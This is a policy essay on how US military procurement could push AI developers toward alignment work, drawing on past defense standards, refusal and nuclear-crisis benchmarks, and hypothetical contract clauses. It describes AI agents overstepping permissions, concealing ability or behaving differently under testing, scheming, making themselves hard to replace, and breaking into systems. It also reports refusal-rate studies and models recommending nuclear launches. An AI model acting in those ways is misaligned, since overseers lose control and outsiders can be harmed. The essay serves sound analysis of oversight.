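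The Pentagon might have gained a larger role. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a draft framework in May that would have required it to lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments. A developer whose model failed could then have lost every government customer in the country. But in the testing agreements that followed, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to their models, with reduced or disabled safeguards, to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rather than the Pentagon, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*.

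CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and still had not published it in September. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reviewed the draft. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, adds that the framework excludes open models and encourages companies to share other models with the government close to release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics fear the secret rules could give some companies a head start. If the critics are right, joining the framework has commercial value, and the government could ask for something in return.

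Some evidence suggests that the prospect of losing contracts made companies offer safety measures. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on August 5 that tech giants were pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing", while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. The report came two weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The companies were also worried about lawsuits, new laws and nervous business customers, so federal contracts may have been only a small part of their motivation. Because the measures were secret, it is hard to tell whether they changed any model or mainly calmed officials.

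### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 could give the government power over developers that don't sell to it. The law lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before other orders, and lets the government demand information about industries that national defense depends on.

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden used the power to demand information. Companies training models above a very high computing threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. When the scheme started in January 2024, the companies had committed to certain categories of tests, but there was not yet a common standard (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), so two developers could run very different tests and both comply.

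The duty to report lasted about a year. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The scheme failed because it rested on an executive order, which the next president could revoke on his own. Still, it showed that the government could demand safety information from developers without buying their products.

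Hegseth's threat in February 2026 went much further, because he wanted to use the act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. The act clearly lets the government have its orders for an existing product filled first, but it's much less clear that it could make a company train a different one. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court decided the question. A future secretary who wanted to compel alignment work would face the same legal uncertainty, and the forced research would probably be poor. Demands for test results have a firmer legal basis.

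### Several suppliers

Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon more bargaining power and makes it harder for any one of them to impose conditions. Suppose three developers offer convoy-planning agents of about the same quality, and switching between them would cost the Army $5 million. If a developer insists on a condition that the Army would pay more than $5 million to avoid, the Army will switch. If there were only one capable supplier, the Army might have to accept the condition.

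The Army could use the same competition to get a safeguard. If it announced that it would buy only agents with logs nobody can alter, and those logs cost $3 million to build, one developer would probably agree in order to take business from the others. The rest would then have to match it or drop out. This works only if the Army is willing to go without an agent until a developer complies. Otherwise, if every developer refuses, it will have to drop the requirement.

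Competition leads developers to remove safeguards more easily than to add them, because removing them takes less work. A developer can permit more uses by signing a contract amendment, and turning off a filter is nearly as easy. Finding out why a model behaves differently when nobody is watching could take years of research and still fail.

Suppliers could resist by acting together. During the February dispute, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to "stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Both companies made agreements for classified networks anyway. A joint refusal would have required each company to trust its rivals not to take the contract.

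Frontier models still aren't as interchangeable as fuel or boots. They have different strengths, their quality ranking changes every few months, and staff have to relearn their tools after a switch. A developer with a clear lead can bargain while that lead lasts.

The Pentagon has also had to work to attract suppliers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Lauren Dailey, a former procurement specialist at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, who said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" there. By contrast, the Pentagon is practically the only American buyer of missiles, so it sets the terms. It uses other transaction agreements to draw in technology companies, and adding demanding safety terms would make those agreements less attractive.

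### The Orange Book

The Pentagon has tried to change commercial computing before. In 1983 its computer security center, at the National Security Agency, published criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The criteria set grades for products from D, the lowest, to A1. A C2 system needed individual logins, control over who could open each file, and a log of security events. An A1 system also needed a mathematical proof that its design followed a formal security policy.

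Government evaluators didn't charge for the assessments, but companies spent heavily on documentation and engineers, and an evaluation could take years. A 1987 federal policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" asked for C2 protection by 1992 on shared systems with sensitive information. Enforcement was loose, and agencies kept buying unrated products.

Even the modest C2 grade influenced ordinary computers. Microsoft designed Windows NT with C2 in mind, partly to sell to the government, and companies also wanted logins and file permissions. But NT 3.5 received its rating in July 1995, two months after Microsoft had released the next version. The evaluation also covered only computers without a network connection, and few offices wanted to use them that way.

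The top grade, A1, did much worse commercially. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s developing a system to meet A1, but canceled it during customer trials in 1990 because it expected too few sales. Export controls shrank the market for A1 products further. By the end of the 1990s, the United States and its allies were replacing the Orange Book with shared international criteria. A1 resembles a demand for proof that a model is aligned, in that few other customers would have paid for it, but unlike with such a proof, people knew how to build an A1 system.

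### Ada

In the 1970s the Pentagon's software used hundreds of programming languages and dialects, which made it expensive to maintain. The Pentagon held a competition for a single language that would prevent many common mistakes, and named the winner Ada. From 1983 it required Ada for new mission-critical systems, and in 1990 Congress extended the requirement to all Pentagon software where Ada was cost-effective.

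Defense contractors either complied or asked for a waiver, which the Pentagon often granted. Those that complied had to train their staff and buy expensive early compilers (the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run). Most commercial programmers preferred C and later C++, which had cheaper tools and more jobs. By the 1990s the commercial market had grown far larger than the military one, and the Pentagon was paying extra to use a different language from most commercial programmers. In 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended keeping the mandate only for warfighting software, but the Pentagon dropped it altogether in April 1997.

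Ada survived where civilian customers had the same needs as the military. Boeing used it for most of the software on the 777 airliner, and it is still common in aviation and rail. The mandate made Ada available to those industries, but it couldn't create demand among ordinary software companies.

### The Capability Maturity Model

The most successful of these standards rated companies instead of products. In 1986 the Air Force wanted a way to tell which contractors could deliver software on time. The Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the Capability Maturity Model and published it in 1991. The model has five levels. At level 1, success depends on exceptional effort by individuals. At level 3, the organization has a defined process that its projects follow, and at level 5 it uses measurements to keep improving that process.

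Pentagon program offices used the ratings to choose contractors, and in 1999 the department told its largest programs to expect a level 3 rating from contractors or a plan to deal with the risk. In 1994 the institute estimated from data supplied by 13 organizations that improvement cost a median of $1,375 per software engineer a year and brought benefits several times as large. Those organizations were probably keener on improvement than average, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

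The model spread well beyond defense because a rating helped companies win other customers. Indian outsourcing companies used their ratings to reassure American and European clients, and by the early 2000s they held most of the world's level 5 ratings. Consumer software companies, whose customers didn't ask for a rating, mostly ignored the model.

A rating could also mislead, because it covered only the part of an organization that assessors had visited. A company could win a contract on one team's rating and do the work with another team. A good process can still produce bad software. An AI developer might document every safety review perfectly and still release an agent that takes the hospital's trucks.

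### Cybersecurity certification

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification shows how long enforcement can take. By the end of 2017, contractors holding certain sensitive information had to meet 110 security requirements, but they largely attested to their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general checked ten contractors and found basic failures, such as weak passwords. The Pentagon then planned the certification scheme, with outside assessors, but simplified it after companies complained about the cost. Outside assessments were due to become common only in November 2026, a year after the scheme first appeared in contracts.

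The Pentagon expected an outside assessment to cost a small company a little over $100,000, before any repairs to its systems. Most companies that depend on defense work will pay, but others may leave the defense market. Purchases of only off-the-shelf products are exempt. The scheme doesn't make suppliers' products safer, so its effect on commercial customers is indirect. It's too early to know whether the scheme will reduce theft.

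### When a requirement reached commercial products

In these cases, the Pentagon's share of a supplier's revenue mattered less than whether other customers wanted the same thing. C2 features and maturity ratings spread when they helped suppliers sell to other customers. The table applies this condition and four others to frontier models.

| Condition | Evidence from the past | Does it hold for frontier models? |
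|---|---|---|
| Other customers want it | C2 and maturity ratings spread, while A1 found few buyers | Yes for agents that respect permissions, less clearly for research on hidden behavior |
| It fits into the ordinary product | Windows NT included C2 features for everyone | Partly, because developers can confine a change to a military version |
| Outsiders can check it | Assessors could look for logs or a defined process | Yes for security and incident reports, not yet for behavior when unobserved |
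| Checks keep up with new versions | NT's rating came after its successor, while a maturity rating covered a whole organization | Hard for tests of each model, easier for a developer's practices |
| The buyer enforces it | Ada waivers and self-assessed cybersecurity weakened both rules | Doubtful, since a Pentagon board can waive some tests |

Demand from other customers is the most promising addition to the Pentagon's bargaining power. A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts has as much reason as the Army to insist that the agent stay within its permissions. If the Pentagon paid for a good test of whether agents do so, banks could use it too, and a developer that improved its results would gain far more than one military contract. But few banks will pay to learn whether a model would deceive its developer in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, though the break-ins of 2026 may have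 made some more willing.

The government can also put more of its purchasing behind a demand by making it at every agency. The White House memorandum behind the "unbiased AI" rules applies across federal agencies, so a developer can't avoid the rules by selling to a different department. But the memorandum exempts national security systems and only encourages agencies to apply the rules to them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). An alignment clause with the same exemption might not cover the classified networks where mistakes are most dangerous.

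Enforcement also depends on the Pentagon keeping the same priorities long enough for developers to meet them. The Software Engineering Institute worked on its maturity models for about 25 years, through several administrations. But within about two years, the Pentagon changed its priorities for Tradewinds, its marketplace where companies pitch AI products. Late in the Biden administration, it sought products that would promote "a culture of responsible AI" and provide guardrails. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Pentagon wants products that increase lethality and agents that help select targets.

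## Would military contracts narrow AI safety to mission assurance?

Even if the Pentagon got developers to do more safety work, it might get too narrow a kind. A buyer that cares about missions could pay developers to fix the faults that lose missions and ignore all others, until "safe" meant little more than "does what the military needs". The worry can be stated as an argument:

1. The military defines failure by the mission.
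2. Developers put their safety staff on whatever the customer measures.
3. Secrecy keeps the results from other researchers.
4. Therefore, work on failures that don't hurt the mission shrinks.

The evidence for these premises is uneven. Published tests of military models fit the claim about missions fairly well, but there is little public information about safety staff. Secrecy is a problem, though some military research is open. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want a model that stays under control.

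### What a military buyer would count as failure

The convoy-planning agent could misbehave in many ways. The table asks whether a military buyer would count each one as a failure.

| Behavior | Example | Would the buyer count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | The agent routes trucks over a bridge that no longer exists | Yes |
| Acting beyond authorization | It takes the hospital's trucks | Yes, if someone checks where the trucks came from |
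| Refusing a lawful order | It won't plan an ammunition delivery | Yes, immediately |
| Helping an authorized user do something unlawful | An officer uses it to starve civilians in a besieged town | Yes in law, but a mission test could score it as a success |
| Concealing ability in tests | It pretends it can't break into a network | Yes, if anyone finds out |
| Harming outsiders | It jams a civilian port's booking system to get a berth | Sometimes |
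| Pursuing aims that leave task performance intact | It builds schedules that only it can adjust, so that it is hard to replace | Probably not while the convoys arrive on time |

The military's interests match those of safety researchers best on confident errors, and they are also close on authorization. An officer who took another unit's trucks without permission would be in trouble even if his convoy arrived early, and an army has good reason to hold software to the same rule. Concealed ability should worry a commander too, because he might give an agent access to a network that he would have withheld had he known the agent could hack. Whether a test can detect the concealment is a separate problem.

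Unlawful help from an AI agent is harder to catch because the institution and the user want different things. The Pentagon is bound by the law of war, but an officer who asks for an unlawful plan and gets it won't report the agent for providing it, so someone outside his chain of command would have to check what the agent did.

Outsiders have some protection, since Directive 3000.09 counts unacceptable collateral damage as a failure. But Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its efforts to assess the risk of civilian harm. They also warn that soldiers may defer too readily to a model's recommendations, so a human check won't necessarily protect the people affected. Less violent harms, such as the trouble at the port, might not appear in any military test.

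The final row is the hardest. If the agent copied itself to a spare Army server, a security team could treat that as a breach. But awkward schedules don't break any rules, so the Army might discover the problem only when it tried to switch suppliers.

### What refusal tests count

Refusals are the easiest of these behaviors to measure, and two groups published results for military questions in 2026. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might classify as unsafe. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable. They tested 31 public models on the questions, and the results for seven of them show how much the models differed.

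| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected, left blank or lacked the knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |

These are public models from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The versions that developers supply to the military may refuse much less. The veterans also chose questions likely to provoke a refusal, so the rates don't measure how often a model would refuse a soldier's ordinary request.

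*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found few refusals. It tested 21 models, mostly older or smaller ones, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%, compared with about a quarter of the veterans' questions. The difference is probably because *ARMOR 2025* asked about rules and screened its questions for violence. A question about when an officer may open fire is less likely to trigger a refusal than one about how to attack something.

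FitzGerald and colleagues treat refusals as a fault because they consider all 221 questions in their test legitimate, and Johns and colleagues count any refusal as a failure. A model that never refused anything would therefore get a perfect refusal score on either test, even if it would also help an officer starve a town. Neither group tested whether a model declines unlawful orders from an authorized user. The disputed OpenAI document with the phrase "minimal refusal rates" has the same gap.

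Johns and colleagues test whether a model knows the law of armed conflict. One question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. The best models averaged 95.4% across the categories and the worst 81.1%. This shows that a test built for the military can include lawfulness, but the model only has to pick the right rule from three options, which is much easier than applying the rule when an officer wants something else.

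Making a model refuse less can also damage it in ways a military buyer would notice. FitzGerald and colleagues took EdgeRunner's own small military model, which answered only 3% of the veterans' questions, and edited it to refuse less. They then retested it on other military tasks and on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

| Version | Veterans' questions answered | Change in military task scores | Change in TruthfulQA score |
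|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 3.0% | — | — |
| Moderately edited | 69.5% | −2.0% | −13.0% |
| Heavily edited | 93.1% | −14.3% | −17.3% |

The changes are relative to the original model's scores. A buyer who looked only at the military average would think the moderate edit had done almost no harm, although the model had become noticeably worse at rejecting falsehoods. The heavy edit also hurt military work, lowering scores on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft by 24%.

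This result comes from one small model and one method of editing, so a frontier developer that retrained its model carefully might lose much less. FitzGerald and colleagues themselves want military models trained from the start without the data that teaches refusals. They think developers should drop only the behaviors that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission and keep the other safeguards.

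That is a fairly mild form of the mission-based definition of safety. It allows any safeguard that doesn't hinder the mission. But a safeguard that sometimes does, such as asking for a second signature before cutting off a town's food, would be at risk even if it also prevented serious harm.

### What simulated crises reward

A model's advice in a crisis is harder to grade than a refusal, because experts disagree about the right answer. Early research on this used much weaker models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played national decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Studies from 2026 use newer models and reach conflicting results.

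In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline, and occasionally a simulated accident made a model's action more extreme than the one it had chosen.

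| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are shares of each model's games, of which there were few. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice further. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing badly.

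The results for GPT-5.2 illustrate the narrowing argument. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game, but with one it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight. A buyer who scored models by victories would have preferred its behavior under a deadline. Payne points out that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

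*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presents an even sharper conflict between winning and restraint. Nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. The models were told that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and their instructions didn't mention morality or civilians. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory without any risk of retaliation. In one scenario, Alpha was certain to win even without a launch.

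In English, four of the nine models launched a nuclear attack in all 30 runs of that scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. A model that always launched was playing perfectly by the rules of the game, so only a buyer who had decided beforehand to count a pointless nuclear attack as a failure would have scored it lower.

The language of the prompt also mattered for some models. Claude Sonnet didn't launch at all in the Japanese version of the scenario. In a separate experiment, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and launches fell from 93% to 37%. Such results are fragile, since adding an instruction to write out the analysis in English had raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%.

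Under other conditions, models rarely recommend using nuclear weapons. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the countries and wording and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

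All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched every time with Touchent's English prompts, used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, and almost never chose them in the CSIS scenarios by Jensen and colleagues. Touchent's game rewarded a launch, while Jensen and colleagues gave the models a single question with five options and no reward for winning. An officer couldn't tell from any one of these results what the model would advise in a real crisis.

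Jensen and colleagues also found inconsistency that a military buyer would recognize as a problem. When they asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. But consistency alone isn't enough, since Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often.

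The models' answers also depended on which country they advised. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference could reflect bias or a sensible reading of different national policies, but the researchers couldn't tell which because they had no human answers for comparison.

Newer models still respond strongly to how a crisis is presented. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute between allies over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, and emphasizing norms greatly reduced escalation. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore strongly influence the advice a model gives.

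These experiments don't show that the Pentagon would choose the most aggressive model. Generals usually want to avoid a pointless nuclear war, and a sensible military score would penalize one. But whoever designs the score has to include restraint explicitly, because a simple count of missions accomplished doesn't measure it.

### Would safety thresholds fall?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), the best-developed criticism of safety in military AI, argues that AI companies are weakening the military's standards more than the military is weakening theirs.

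Khlaaf and Myers West start from a distinction made by Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the study of nuclear risk. Engineers can measure a risk, but in a democracy, deciding how much of it people should bear is a political matter. Governments never settled how much AI risk was acceptable, so AI companies set their own thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West think that talk of an arms race with China then made the companies' looser thresholds seem patriotic.

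Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of borrowing terms from safety engineering without following its methods. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one specific use in one specific environment. The developer of an agent that plans military convoys, for example, would have to list what could go wrong on mountain roads at night, show how likely each hazard was, and compare the total risk with a limit set in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies use the term for broad claims about a model's capabilities, with no such limit.

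Established engineering standards set numerical limits on failure rates. The lowest of four common safety levels allows a system to fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows between 0.001% and 0.01%. By the rule of three, about 30 independent trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate no higher than 10%, the upper limit for the lowest level. Showing a rate no higher than 0.01%, the upper limit for the highest level, would take about 30,000. If the Pentagon applied such standards strictly, it would keep frontier models out of many uses for which it already buys them.

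Military safety engineering aims to protect people, the environment and valuable equipment as well as the mission, which partly undermines the narrowing argument. A military buyer that followed its own standards would ask for more evidence than most AI companies now give their customers. The danger, then, is that the Pentagon abandons those standards to buy models faster. Toh and Ayoub's account of cuts to testing and to work on civilian harm suggests this is already happening.

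But traditional safety engineering would not catch everything in the table either. It traces how particular faults lead to particular hazards, which works well for a brake or a valve but is less useful for a model that behaves well because it has recognized a test. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss many claims about models acting autonomously as speculative. That position was easier to defend in April 2025 than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Their demand for numerical limits is still sound, but someone also has to look for hazards that the engineers didn't list.

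### Do safety staff follow the contract?

Military contracts could plausibly draw safety researchers away from other work, but public accounts of the contracts don't include the figures needed to check this. Those figures would have to show how many safety researchers each developer moved to military work and what they had been doing before.

The contracts do show that companies assign engineers to support military customers. The February amendment lets OpenAI's embedded engineers work at combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", according to The Intercept. These engineers help the military install and use the models. It's unclear whether any of them left safety research to do this work.

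Suppose a developer has 60 safety researchers and the Army wants six of them to study why a convoy-planning agent exceeds its permissions. If the developer hires six new people, its other research continues as before. If it transfers six of its current researchers, its other work loses a tenth of its staff, although they may discover something useful about agents in general. The effect could be worse if the Army asked for six specialists in reducing refusals.

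Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company is unlikely for now to organize most of its safety research around them. But moving even a few experts to military work can matter a lot in a small field. Classified projects also require security clearances, which normally go only to US citizens, so a developer might have few candidates for a given task.

### What stays secret

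Secrecy limits what the public can learn about the safety of military AI. FitzGerald and colleagues keep their tests of military knowledge private "for national security reasons", though members of the US military and civil servants may ask to audit them. The government has redacted the testing and oversight sections of OpenAI's agreement. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that company secrecy about how a developer built a model and military classification of how the military uses it reinforce each other.

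The Pentagon and AI developers may each lack information that the other has. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor systems that companies own. Developers, in turn, may not know how the military uses their models. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. The Intercept reports that he said he didn't know. A developer can't investigate its model's part in a disaster if it doesn't learn that the model may have been involved.

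Secrecy could easily keep a useful discovery from other customers. Suppose Army testers find that the convoy-planning agent stays within its permissions only when messages carry an exercise label. A bank may be using an agent built on the same model, with the same tendency to behave better in tests. If the Army classifies the finding and the developer treats it as a trade secret, the bank's testers will have to find the problem themselves.

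However, much of this research is public. The Office of Naval Research helped fund the study by Johns and colleagues, who published their results, categories and sample questions. CSIS and Scale AI released the scenarios, prompts and answers from the nuclear benchmark. EdgeRunner published its refusal rates, including unflattering ones for its own models, and offers one of its three sets of refusal questions to other researchers.

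Some secrecy also makes tests better, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. The Army has a good reason to hide its 300 supply problems, and perhaps the exact weakness of an agent it still uses. It has much less reason to hide the general finding that a label changed the agent's behavior. The premise about secrecy holds for many military details, but the Pentagon can choose to publish more of what it learns about models.

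### Nuclear weapons and the value of control

Armed forces have strong reasons to want some kinds of alignment. A military agent that exceeds its authority could start a fight that no commander ordered, which is far more serious than a shop's chatbot giving an unauthorized refund. Armed forces also need systems to report uncertainty honestly, because officers send people into danger based on those reports. And they have more reason than most customers to want software that resists tampering, because their enemies pay people to tamper with it.

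The rules for nuclear weapons are the best precedent for a military that puts control ahead of convenience. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) contains four standards for what it calls surety, meaning the safety, security and control of these weapons:

- A weapon in an accident must not produce a nuclear explosion.
- Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon without an order from the proper authority.
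- Nobody may do so by mistake, either in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
- The military must prevent unauthorized access and unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means".

The last standard's wording reflects a recent change. Until this version, the standards had stayed essentially the same since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The new version brings cybersecurity into the same process as the older safety rules.

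A weapon that fires without an order fails these standards even if it hits an enemy target. Control is part of the mission here because, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine, deterrence is credible only if allies and adversaries trust the United States to prevent accidents, theft and unauthorized use.

A Department of Energy order also requires "dual-Agency judgment" of the weapons by the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which designs and produces them. Both agencies must evaluate each weapon for as long as it exists, and they have a duty to protect public health and the environment. So the precedent includes harm to outsiders, at least from accidents and other unintended effects of handling the weapons.

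The same approach would suit much of what the convoy-planning agent does wrong. The Army could require that the agent never use a password it hadn't been assigned, under any conditions, including a network attack. The Army would then count the theft of the hospital's trucks as a failure no matter how well the convoy did. A rule like this could also reveal some hidden aims, since an agent trying to copy itself to another server would need access it didn't have.

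Extending the precedent raises three difficulties. The first is that the nuclear standards prevent launches the proper authority hasn't ordered, but don't require its orders to be wise. Other law limits what a commander may order, but an agent built only to obey authorized users would still help the officer starve the town.

A language model is also harder to safeguard than a nuclear weapon because it can take many more actions. "Arm" and "launch" are clear events that engineers can block with locks and procedures. A language model with ordinary access to a computer can do thousands of things, many of them harmful only in combination. An agent can make itself hard to replace without taking any forbidden action. Even for nuclear weapons, these safeguards "do not provide absolute assurance", according to an older Department of Defense manual.

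The government controls the design of its nuclear weapons and can study one type for decades. But a frontier AI developer trains its own model, usually keeps the weights, and may replace the model within months. The Pentagon would need far more access to the model to apply anything like nuclear surety to an AI agent.

The precedent refutes the strong form of the narrowing argument, in which a military buyer can care only about results. For more than 60 years, armed forces have treated unauthorized success as failure when the stakes seemed high enough. It's much less certain that they would do the same for lower-stakes software, such as a program that schedules trucks.

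### Would other safety work shrink?

Even if the Pentagon wants nothing beyond mission assurance, research on other failures will shrink only if military work takes people or money from it, or if developers stop thinking it worthwhile. At their current size, military contracts probably can't cause much of either by themselves. Banks and hospitals still want models that don't harm their customers, and developers have their own reasons to study hidden aims in their models.

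Safety work is more likely to narrow in the versions that developers build for the military. A developer could keep a full set of safety tests for its public model and give the Army a version tested mainly for accuracy, security and low refusal rates. The developer would not have cut any safety research, but the model with access to weapons and secret networks would have had fewer checks for help with unlawful acts or harm to outsiders.

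A military test could also influence the rest of the market. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military safety standards sometimes set precedents for civilian ones. The spread of the Capability Maturity Model showed that this can happen without large contracts. If buyers came to trust a Pentagon score as a sign that a model is safe, a hospital might rely on it without knowing that the score counted every refusal as a mistake. A good test of whether agents stay within their permissions could spread the same way.

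## What would a contract that required alignment work have to say?

No contract made public so far obliges a developer to show that its model stays within its permissions when nobody is watching. This section describes a hypothetical agreement that would. The Army buys the convoy-planning agent through an other transaction agreement with a ceiling of $200 million and about $2 million obligated at signing, as in the 2025 awards. Officials have to write each safety term themselves and persuade the developer to agree to it.

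The agreement has a clause for each of the five places where a buyer can attach a safety demand. Its deadlines and thresholds are only illustrations. A real agreement would need careful definitions, above all of "unauthorized action". Here, an agent takes an unauthorized action when it uses access nobody gave it, exceeds its written permissions, tampers with a log, or tells planners something its own records contradict.

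### Eligibility: access for an outside evaluator

> The Army will consider an offer only if the company lets an evaluator, whom the Army chooses and pays, test the model before the award. The evaluator may turn off the company's filters, read the model's unedited reasoning and logs, and study its internal workings on the company's premises.

A company would satisfy this clause by submitting a signed access agreement and a letter from the evaluator confirming that the company provided the access. The Army's contracting officer checks for both and rejects any offer that lacks either. The Army can easily enforce the clause at this stage because it doesn't yet depend on the model.

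The Army pays the evaluator because an evaluator that relied on the developer for work would have a reason to be lenient. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for Britain, in which the Ministry of Defence would buy testing and monitoring from accredited companies separately from the AI.

Developers may decline, so the clause lets the evaluator work on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights. Google, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI have already agreed to government tests with reduced safeguards. If every developer still refused, the Army could use an open model, whose weights anyone can inspect, or keep its human planners.

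### Deliverable: a safety case

> Before the first operational trial, the company will deliver a safety case for planning supply convoys at the named bases over the next six months. It will include the highest rate of unauthorized actions the company expects, the evidence for that rate, the conditions the Army must maintain, and every known reason for doubt.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers normally update them until the system is retired. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a similar approach for the Pentagon, which would organize its evidence about an AI system, from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity tests, under explicit "assurance claims".

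A safety case that a developer writes for itself may be of little use to a customer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week trial in which a team played the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its robot software. The team started from a real safety case by Google DeepMind, which argued that the model couldn't scheme (secretly pursue its own aims) well enough to cause severe harm.

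The team found that RobotCorp couldn't rely on this case. It covered only use inside Google, where Google's staff and systems monitored the model, and RobotCorp would be buying the model without them. The case was also about severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Several objections remained open, including the possibility that the model had recognized that it was being tested. RobotCorp had to write a new case based mostly on its own controls. It then postponed deciding whether to deploy and considered only whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

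The Army would face the same division of work. The developer knows the model, but the Army controls the passwords, the logs and the planners, so the clause requires the developer to list the conditions that the Army must maintain. Barrett and colleagues want frontier developers to supply such "component" cases to all their customers, as suppliers do in the rail and car industries. They know of no component case based on the claim that a model's alignment makes it safe in any setting. The Army would be asking for something new, and should expect large gaps in the first version.

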